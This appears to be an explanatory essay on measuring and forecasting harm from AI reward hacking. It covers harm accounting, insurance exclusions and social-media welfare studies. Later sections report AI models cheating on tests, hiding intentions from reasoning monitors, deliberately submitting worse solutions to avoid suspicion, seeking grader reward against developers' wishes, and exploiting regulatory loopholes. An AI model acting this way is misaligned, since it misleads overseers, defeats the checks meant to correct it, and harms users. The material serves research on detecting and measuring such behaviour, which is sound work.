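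A low measured rate could also mean that a model hides its cheating better. AISI found that models often did not mention cheating in their written reasoning, so a judge that relied on that reasoning would miss those cases. Planted exploits like Efroni's can reveal cheating regardless of what the model writes. Comparing successive models from one developer on such tasks, at several levels of difficulty, would give a clearer answer than ranking all the companies' models together.

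## Putting a value on the harm and following it over time

To turn a failure rate into an amount of harm, we need to know how often people use the system and what each failure costs them. The basic accounting is:

harm = amount of use × failure rate × average loss per failure − losses that would have occurred without the system

Suppose developers run a million coding-agent sessions in a month and 1.9% of them go wrong, the rate at which Transluce found severe monitor evasion. That gives 19,000 failures. The costs in the table are invented.

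| Loss per failure | Share of failures | Number of failures | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 95% | 18,050 | $902,500 |
| $1,000 | 4.9% | 931 | $931,000 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 19 | $1,900,000 |
| All failures | 100% | 19,000 | $3,733,500 |

The average failure costs $196.50, although 95% cost only $50. Half of the total loss comes from 19 sessions out of a million.

The formula subtracts its last term because developers also make mistakes without agents. If they would have made 15,000 mistakes of the same average cost by hand, the agents add only about $0.8 million in losses. If they would have made 25,000, the agents prevent $1.2 million in losses. It is best to report the harm both before and after this subtraction, because it can cancel one person's loss against another's gain. For example, an agent might save developers from some errors but let more faults reach their customers.

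The formula also leaves out benefits such as saved time, so a system can do a good deal of harm by this measure and still be worth using.

### Why small samples miss the largest losses

In the example, a $100,000 loss occurs about once in 53,000 sessions. Transluce studied 8,600 sessions, and a sample of that size would have an 85% chance of containing no such loss. In that case, researchers would estimate the harm at about $1.8 million per million sessions, half the true figure. If the sample included one such loss, the estimate would be about $13.5 million.

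If an event never occurs in a sample, its true rate could still be as high as roughly three divided by the sample size, with 95% confidence. For 8,600 sessions, that allows up to about 350 events per million sessions. At $100,000 each, they would cost $35 million, more than nine times the total in the table.

Researchers would need about 158,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these losses, and more than five million to estimate their frequency to within about 20%. Real data have the same problem. Tang and colleagues found only eleven episodes in which a coding agent caused damage that was hard to reverse. With so few episodes, the true rate could be half or nearly double the observed one.

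A cheaper approach is to measure common, small failures with a random sample and look for large ones in records such as refund requests, court files, insurance claims and companies' incident logs. The sample and the records have to cover the same users and period, or nobody can tell how much use produced the large losses.

### Valuing losses that come without a bill

The working time needed to repair a coding failure gives an estimate of its cost. An evening lost to a social media feed is harder to value, because there is no repair to bill for and the app is free. Economists therefore ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up a product, a sum called willingness to accept.

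To encourage honest answers, researchers often have participants make a real trade. A participant states the lowest payment they would take to give up the product, and the researchers draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the stated minimum, the participant gives up the product and receives the amount offered. Otherwise, they keep it. Exaggerating the minimum can't raise the payment, but it can make the participant miss an offer they would have liked.

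Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections and compared them with a randomly chosen control group. Those who deactivated spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, but were less politically polarized and reported higher well-being. After the experiment they used Facebook less and valued it less, which suggests that the sums people ask for beforehand to give it up may overstate what it is worth to them.

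In two large experiments before the 2020 election, Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) compared people who left a platform for six weeks with people who left for only the first of those weeks. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and 0.041 for those who left Instagram. Both effects are small. An improvement of 0.06 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram effect is also less certain, because it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested, as the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) pointed out.

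People demand money to leave a platform and then feel slightly better without it. Habit may explain some of this, since a user who has never tried leaving can easily misjudge what it would be like. But people can also judge their situation correctly and still pay to keep a product that makes them worse off, if everyone around them uses it.

### Platforms that users wish did not exist

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 US college students. They asked students who used TikTok or Instagram to value four weeks without the app in three situations: leaving alone, leaving when the other participants at their university were also offered money to leave, and having every participant leave together. The researchers said they would carry out the joint deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the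 students at a university.

| Situation | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Need to be paid $55 | Need to be paid $47 |
| Leaving when others have been asked to leave | Need to be paid $39 | Need to be paid $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Students who did not use the platforms wanted them gone even more than users did. When *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) included non-users, the average payment for a joint deactivation rose to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram.

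The sign changes because the two methods compare using the platform with different alternatives. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, being on TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to her. Leaving by herself would cost her another $55, bringing her to −$79. She stays because she would miss what her friends were sharing. The usual measure counts that $55 as a benefit of TikTok, even though she would be $24 better off if nobody on campus had it.

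Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. They asked users who wanted a platform gone why they still used it, and the most common reason was fear of missing out. Students put a large positive value on the existence of map apps, so the method does not automatically produce negative values.

The result is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users would have paid something for a joint deactivation, compared with 46% of Instagram users. But when asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app. Some may have liked the idea of a four-week break on campus without wanting to lose TikTok for good.

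The sample may also overrepresent people who were unhappy with the platforms, because only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. But participants thought the joint Instagram deactivation had only about a 45% chance of happening, and those who thought it more likely put a more negative value on the platform, so the true value for these students could be lower than the table suggests.

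To measure the harm to everyone, "without the system" in the accounting formula has to mean that nobody has it. The cost of leaving while everyone else stays is the right figure for one person deciding whether to quit. But neither figure isolates the harm of ranking posts by engagement, because the students would have given up their friends' posts along with the ranking. A closer test would ask how much they would pay to have the whole campus switch to a different ranking.

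### The value of chatbots to their users

Researchers have used a similar method on chatbots, but so far mainly to measure benefits. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. In March 2026, the average user would have needed $124.50, up from $98 in July 2025. Across about 115 million adult users, that comes to $172 billion a year.

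Half of the users would have given up chatbots for about $11, so the average depends heavily on a minority who value them very highly. The offers were hypothetical, and the estimate leaves out externalities. It also assumes that other people keep using chatbots, so it corresponds to the $55 that students needed to quit TikTok while others kept using it. It doesn't show whether users would prefer a world without chatbots.

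There is some evidence of similar social pressure around AI. Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI* describes experiments with about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Parents were willing to pay $1.83 more for a three-month subscription for their own child for each extra 10 percentage points of local teenagers who used AI. Some parents read about a field experiment in which students' quantitative reasoning scores fell by nearly 20% when they were later tested without AI. These parents were more likely to support a ban in schools but no less willing to pay. Parents' willingness to pay for AI is therefore a poor guide to how much good they think it does.

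Willingness-to-accept surveys, like thumbs ratings, miss any harm that users have not noticed. Someone whose chatbot has reinforced his delusions might demand a lot of money to stop using it, and the survey would record his answer as a large benefit.

### Lawsuits as a measure of harm

Settlements such as Meta's and RealPage's are poor measures of harm, partly because the sum depends on each side's chances in court. If a product has cost its users $100 million and they have a 30% chance of winning in court, a settlement of around $30 million would be reasonable for both sides, before legal costs. With a 60% chance, a reasonable settlement for the same harm would be about $60 million.

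A jury award is tied more closely to one person's losses, but the people who sue are not a random sample of users, so nobody can estimate the harm to all teenagers by scaling up the $6 million award in Los Angeles. Punitive damages and per-violation penalties don't measure loss.

Counting lawsuits is no better, because much of the litigation isn't about reward hacking. Insurance Journal (2026) cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% from 2021 to 2025, but many of those suits concern patents, copyright, privacy and what companies told their shareholders. One of the largest payments so far, Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, was for pirating books, according to S&P Global.

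### Insurance claims and the AI exclusions

Paid insurance claims could be a better measure. An insurer usually checks that a loss occurred and what it cost, and it knows how many customers it covers, so it can calculate a rate. If 10,000 insured firms make 12 valid claims in a year, averaging $40,000 each, the cost is $48 per firm. Paid claims still leave out uninsured people, losses too small to claim, and wrongs that cost no money.

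Ordinary business policies were mostly silent about AI until recently, so some of them may have covered AI losses without anyone planning it. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, published forms that exclude generative AI. Insurance Journal describes three versions for general liability policies:

- The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
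- A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- The third excludes bodily injury and property damage connected with a company's products or completed work.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any use of AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers also sought exclusions. By April 2026 states had approved more than 80% of such requests, according to reporting by The Information cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

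Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of these exclusions as of July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. The records are insurers' filings with the states. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers have it in their policies. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

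Under the broadest ISO form, a builder who used AI for one estimate on an otherwise ordinary job could have a later claim on that job excluded.

The exclusions are not evidence that AI has already caused large losses. One of insurers' main worries is that many customers could suffer losses at once, as Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay between $8 million and $12 million in about 19 years out of 20, and can set its prices accordingly. If all the firms use the same model and a faulty update hits them together, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but in the second case the insurer could go bankrupt.

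Lam argues that exclusions keep the market stable, because an insurer that could not exclude a new risk might refuse to cover the customer at all. CSIS, a Washington think tank, replies that insurers are "regulating by withdrawal" when they could be setting standards for safe use. The gap may be temporary, as it was for cyber insurance. The law firm Fenwick notes that insurers first covered hacking by accident under general policies, then excluded it, and eventually sold separate cover. Some companies, including the start-up Testudo, already sell AI cover, and Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are explicitly adding it to their policies.

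In the meantime, the exclusions make insurance claims a less reliable record of harm. If 12 firms suffer AI losses every year and an exclusion removes 10 of them from cover, paid claims will drop from 12 to 2 even though the firms lose as much as before. Anyone using claims to follow harm over time would need to know which policies had an exclusion each year.

### Falling rates and growing use

AI developers usually report progress as a lower failure rate, but the number of failures also depends on how much the systems are used. If the rate falls from 4% to 1% while use grows tenfold, there are 2.5 times as many failures.

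| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1 million | 10 million | × 10 |
| Failure rate | 4% | 1% | × 0.25 |
| Failures | 40,000 | 100,000 | × 2.5 |
| Average loss per failure | $200 | $60 | × 0.3 |
| Total loss | $8 million | $6 million | × 0.75 |

With these invented figures, a developer could say that its product had become four times as reliable, a critic could say that it now failed more people than ever, and both would be right. The total loss fell because the average loss per failure fell. If that average had stayed at $200, the total would have risen to $20 million.

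The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* already tracks the benefits of chatbots by repeating its survey and separating growth in users from growth in value per user. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the estimated annual benefit rose by about $56 billion. By the lab's method, higher value per user accounts for about $31 billion of that, new users for about $19 billion, and the combination of the two for the rest. The estimate had reached $183 billion by July 2026, but only because there were more users; value per user fell slightly. A similar series for harm would separate changes in use, failure rate and average loss.

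### What a usable series would need

The publisher should write down what counts as a failure and keep that definition for years. It can report new kinds of failure on a separate line, because adding them to the old total would make the product seem to have got worse.

Model judges change over time even when the definitions they apply stay the same, so a sample of old sessions needs to be re-scored with each new judge. Suppose one judge flags 2% of sessions in 2026 and a better one flags 3% in 2027. If the newer judge also flags 2.8% of the stored sessions from 2026, the change of judge accounts for 0.8 of the 1 percentage point rise. Re-scoring requires keeping a random set of old transcripts, with users' consent and identifying details removed.

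Exposure means the amount of use that could have led to a failure. Sessions are a convenient unit but can be misleading when agents take on longer jobs. If the average session grows from one hour to four and the failure rate per session doubles, the rate per hour has halved. The series should therefore report users, sessions and hours of agent work, broken down by type of task.

The publisher should report the number of failures separately for each range of loss and adjust the dollar limits for inflation. A random sample is enough for failures that cause small losses, but the publisher should try to find every case in the highest range. Even then, an increase from 19 severe cases to 25 could easily be due to chance. The publisher should also count deception and unfair treatment separately, because a wrong that costs nobody any money would otherwise fall into the lowest range.

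An outside auditor should draw the sample, check some of the labels by hand, including those on sessions the judge did not flag, and contact some users weeks later to ask about losses that don't show up in the transcript. The company should not be able to choose which records the auditor sees or block publication of the results. It would be better for a regulator or an industry-wide fee to pay for the audit than for the company to do so, because an auditor that hopes to sell the company other services has a reason to be lenient.

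No company publishes a series with all five features for any of the systems discussed here. Finding out what happened to users afterwards would probably cost the most, since developers already have records of use and can run a model judge cheaply.

### How companies could game the measure

A published harm figure is also a proxy. If customers, regulators or insurers reward a low number, companies may lower it without preventing harm.

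The simplest trick is to inflate the denominator of the failure rate. A product with 100,000 failures in 10 million sessions has a failure rate of 1%. If the company starts counting another 10 million trivial sessions, such as automatic greetings, the rate drops to 0.5% although the same number of people are harmed. Publishing the number of failures next to the rate exposes this.

A company could also make failures harder to record. It might hide the complaint form, give refunds only to users who agree to stay silent, or split one $120,000 loss into several smaller incidents that each fall below the top severity band. It could turn away vulnerable users, which would reduce serious incidents on its own service but might leave those people with a worse chatbot or no help.

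Training against the measure is harder to detect. As with Yang and colleagues' detector, an agent rewarded for passing the judge's checks might learn to evade them, for instance by leaving out bad news. The measured rate of overselling would then fall, but users would be just as misinformed. A chatbot could also reduce complaints by persuading users that nothing had gone wrong.

Fixed definitions make this worse, because a company has years to learn what the measure misses. But a measure that changes every year can't show a trend. The auditor can keep the public definition fixed while keeping the sampled sessions and some of the checks secret, and can forbid developers to use the official judge in training. It can also compare the series with evidence the developer doesn't control, such as follow-up interviews and insurance claims from policies that still cover AI. If the official failure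 rate halves while users report as many losses per hour of use as before, the auditor should suspect that the measure is missing failures before concluding that the product has improved.

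## Predictions of wider harm and the arguments over them

An auditor can repair a gamed measure as long as someone understands what it misses. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) predicted that people will eventually lose that understanding. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short time. A campaign can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for her is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Christiano expects machine learning to make trial and error far more powerful, which would widen the gap between how well people can pursue easily measured goals and how well they can pursue others.

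Police forces could then drive down reported crime by discouraging complaints, and companies could raise profits by manipulating customers. He expects people to cope for a while by noticing such problems, improving the proxies and adding restrictions. As the systems become more complex, the repair work also becomes too hard for people to do unaided, so they automate it, and the automated repair pursues its own easily measured goal.

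The post gives no dates, and it predicts that people will get richer for a while, so growing prosperity wouldn't count against it. But it implies two predictions that researchers could check. First, results that institutions measure should improve faster than results they don't, so recorded crime might fall while surveys of victims show no change. Second, replacing a bad proxy should take longer as AI improves, and more of the replacements should fail. The second prediction is more distinctive, since institutions were gaming crime figures long before AI.

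In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman objected that a slow decline would be unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks, and that if they could no longer do that, they would soon lose control almost entirely. This is less reassuring about harm short of catastrophe, because a company that profits from clicks may not want to reverse the harm even if it can.

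### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a related prediction that doesn't depend on reward hacking. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers with wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police who will follow orders. If AI takes over the work, institutions will have less reason to look after people, even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asked.

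Some institutions already use proxies that reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive AI adoption, since a firm that keeps close human oversight may lose out to one that doesn't. They also expect people to invest less in skills they think AI will soon replace.

Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, which is far beyond bounded harm, but the early stages should show up in ordinary statistics. One is the share of US GDP that goes to workers, which has been about 60% for over a century. They suggest also tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much those systems spend without supervision, and how complex legislation becomes.

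The prediction has no thresholds, so anyone who wants to test it has to add some, for example that labour's share will fall below 50% within ten years. Such a fall would not be enough to confirm the prediction, because people could live on dividends or public payments and still control their governments through elections. The distinctive claim is that institutions will respond less to people as they need people less. Researchers could test this by checking whether public opinion predicts policy less well in places where wages supply a shrinking share of tax revenue.

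*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The scenarios also assume that institutions will keep handing over decisions, which seems the weaker assumption because a court or parliament can refuse.

### Rediscovering loopholes in real regulations

One step in Christiano's argument is that systems trained to score well under a set of rules will defeat the purpose of those rules. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested this with SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real regulations, but removed the later amendments or court rulings that had closed loopholes. Another 20 contained planted loopholes, and the last 20 retold those 20 systems in fictional worlds.

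Training worked as follows:

1. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules, the scoring method and a list of loopholes already closed. Nobody told it to look for new ones.
2. It wrote several plans for getting a high score.
3. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions, simulated the results and scored them.
4. Reinforcement learning made the high-scoring kinds of plan more likely.
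5. The software wrote a new rule against each successful exploit, and the cycle began again.

The table shows the average share of known loopholes that each method found with the same number of attempts. Only the first method changed the model itself.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| Sampling many plans at once | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
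| Combining and mutating prompts | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Repeated prompting with the list of closed loopholes | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |

On the real regulations, 91% of the trained model's strategies matched a known loophole. But the untrained model found more than half of the loopholes just by writing many plans, and it did better than the trained model in the fictional worlds. News reports and policy documents had described the real loopholes, so they may have been in the model's pretraining data. The study is good evidence that a model asked only for a high score will exploit loopholes, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning causes this.

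In one simulation, the model earned points for getting a traveller to a destination cheaply. Its plan included hidden-city ticketing, booking a cheaper flight that continues past the real destination and skipping the last leg. The plan also had the traveller carry only hand luggage and leave their frequent-flyer account off the booking. It matched nine of the ten fixes on the researchers' list. The traveller saves money at the airline's expense, so exploiting a loophole does not always harm the public.

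The usual safeguards had little effect. Making penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first exploit but barely reduced the number of loopholes found. The model often refused when the researchers asked for loopholes directly, but almost never refused when they asked it to maximize a score. When asked to review its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative.

Liu and colleagues also ran five of the simulations for 100 rounds instead of ten. The model kept finding loopholes throughout, often by rewording an old exploit to comply with the new rule. Most simulations reached their highest scores early, however, so the later loopholes were generally worth less. This partly supports Christiano, because the repairs to the rules never finished, but it also suggests that imperfect repairs can limit the damage.

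Real regulators work more slowly than this software, and companies have lawyers who can stop a plan. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measurement of economic damage. They add that regulators could use the same method to find loopholes before a rule takes effect.

### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

Harm could also grow if learning to cheat on one task makes a model behave worse on others. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this effect in a 2025 paper on training for coding tasks. According to Rogero, models that learned to cheat became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A customer who tried the model only in conversation could therefore have missed the problem.

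MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. This may work because a high score then rewards the model for following instructions rather than for breaking rules. Rogero says that researchers don't understand well why the method works, and that later work has found gaps. The method also doesn't fix the faulty tests, so the developer still has to.

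*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes two studies with similar results. Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of low-stakes cheating, and the models then cheated in new settings and sometimes misbehaved in other ways. Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks, each easier to abuse than the last. Success at milder cheating made more serious cheating more likely, and some models tampered with their own reward without training on that task.

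All of these experiments involved models that had learned to cheat, so they cannot show how often ordinary products develop the same problem. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) add in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that MacDiarmid and Denison's teams used closed models and published few training details, which makes it hard to tell whether the results apply elsewhere. If they do, repairing a faulty coding test can help prevent wider harm as well as bad code.

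### Measuring what a model is trying to satisfy

A model that does whatever its grader rewards can behave just like one that does what its developer wants, as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell the two apart by changing a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and measuring how much its behaviour changes. "Belief" here means information that training has built into the model and that affects what it does.

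The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its coding task.

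The researchers did this with early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it had learned the grader rewards, even when this went against the leaders' wishes. The gap also grew on a test that gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

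Højmark and colleagues repeated the measurement with coding choices that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence rose on average across four saved versions and 14 sets of tasks, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. When the conflict in the documents was between users and OpenAI's leaders, with no grader involved, the balance changed much less.

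As a check, they measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat by editing tests. On one coding habit, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. This makes it more likely that the method measures something real.

The main result still comes from a single training run and from versions of o3 that OpenAI had not yet given safety training, so it is weak evidence about the product people used. Before the researchers added any documents, the late version broke its promise at about the 87% rate in the table. Encouragingly, learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise nine times out of ten. A developer whose graders do reward honesty might get honest behaviour wherever the model expects to be graded.

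### When visible misbehaviour falls

That condition makes a falling cheating rate hard to interpret. Suppose one model cheats in 2% of all sessions, while another cheats in 2% of sessions that look like tests and 20% of the rest. Both would score 2% on a standard test, but over a million sessions that don't look like tests, the first would cheat in 20,000 and the second in 200,000.

Some models appear to respond to being graded without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the instructions nor the model's writing in those episodes mentioned grading. Another Anthropic report describes a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect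 score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The Mythos case shows that a model can adjust its cheating to avoid detection, although awareness of a grader does not prove that a model will behave badly without one.

Penalties can also teach models to hide their cheating. Rogero describes research in which developers based part of the training score on a monitor of the models' written reasoning. The models continued to cheat but learned not to reveal their intentions in that reasoning.

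A falling rate can also mean that the model really is cheating less. If a developer repairs the tests that rewarded cheating, training is less likely to teach the model to cheat. To tell whether a decline is real, researchers need to compare results on tests the model can recognize with results from hidden checks during ordinary use. They can also change what the model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, although a more capable model might notice the change. That team had to adjust its method many times to get reliable results, so a finding of no reward-seeking would not be conclusive.

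### The case that harm will correct itself

People who expect these problems to stay manageable make three main arguments. The first is that companies fix faults their customers can see, because they would otherwise lose business. The second, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made in 2025, is that AI adoption is slow enough for institutions to adapt. The third is that the newest models cheat less in some tests, including Gray Swan's, where Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5.

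Slow adoption helps only if institutions respond faster than the product spreads. A hospital may take years to adopt a new system, which leaves time to test it. But OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users in two days. Courts and legislatures respond much more slowly. Facebook changed its ranking weights in 2018, and the states' case against Meta reached a settlement in 2026. UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in 2019, and the patients' lawsuit over it will not go to trial before late 2027.

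A company's incentive to fix a fault depends on who the fault harms and whether they know. Suppose a fault costs people $3 million a year, repairing it costs $1 million, and the company loses business equal to the losses its customers notice.

| Who bears the loss | Business lost per year | Repair pays within a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers, who notice all of it | $3 million | Yes |
| Customers, who notice a fifth of it | $0.6 million | No |
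| People who are not customers | Nothing | No, unless the law makes the company pay |

Market correction should work best for faults that buyers notice, such as deleted databases and broken code, and there is evidence that it does. Replit promised to separate test databases from live ones after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's records. Developers' objections to coding agents, counted per message, fell between early 2025 and April 2026. Correction still requires that customers can tell which product is better and have a competitor to switch to.

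When buyers don't notice a harm, competition can make it worse, because customers may prefer the product that harms them. People rated sycophantic replies more highly than critical ones, and Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs-up ratings than average.

Eshuijs and colleagues recreated this in training. They rewarded 11 open models for satisfying simulated users. Half the users wanted approval for a harmful choice, and the other half were more cautious. In one example, a user hoping to become a model asked whether to start smoking to stay thin. The chatbot praised the idea and answered, "Go for it!" When a cautious new parent asked about smoking to relieve stress, it suggested healthier ways to relax.

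Larger models exploited approval-seeking users less when the chatbot acted as a life coach, but more when it was a general assistant giving advice or discussing politics. Most existing safety tests did not predict which models would behave this way, although sycophancy scores did in the general advice setting. The users were simulated and the models small, so the rates would probably differ in a real product. But the experiment shows why an average satisfaction score gives little warning of this harm. If 5% of users want approval and a chatbot encourages 40% of them to do something harmful, only 2% of all users get the bad advice, and they are the least likely to complain.

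Markets could correct some of this harm if independent testers published results that buyers trusted. An employer choosing a coding agent might well use those results, but someone who likes being told he is right might not.

Some harm falls on people who didn't buy the system, and the buyer may even gain from it, as a petrol station does when its software stops undercutting a rival. The patients whom the health-risk score ranked too low had no say in its purchase. Users of a free social network are in a similar position, because the paying customers are advertisers.

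Competition alone won't fix such faults, and the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe could discourage companies from trying. Public embarrassment sometimes works. OpenAI tightened its test systems after the Hugging Face attack, before any court had ruled. But that attack was sudden, public and easy to trace, unlike a slightly higher rent.

Product market traps such as TikTok don't fit neatly into these groups. Students who already want the platform gone need a way to leave together, and better information would not give them one.

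### Observations that would favour each side

Researchers could collect most of the following evidence within a few years.

| What to measure | Favours wider harm | Favours correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on recognizable tests and in hidden checks of real use | Falls only on the tests | Falls by a similar amount in both |
| Reward-seeking in successive models after safety training | Rises with more reinforcement learning | Stays flat or falls |
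| Time from discovering a harmful proxy to a repair that lasts | Grows | Shrinks |
| Losses that buyers miss or outsiders bear, per hour of use | Rise or stay level while visible faults fall | Fall along with visible faults |
| How well public opinion predicts policy as labour's share of income falls | Gets worse | Stays the same |

Comparing tests with real use would probably be quickest, since developers already have the transcripts. The policy measure would take longest and be the hardest to interpret, because governments can become less responsive for reasons unrelated to AI. Both sides predict a fall in the faults that customers complain about, so seeing one would not support either side over the other.
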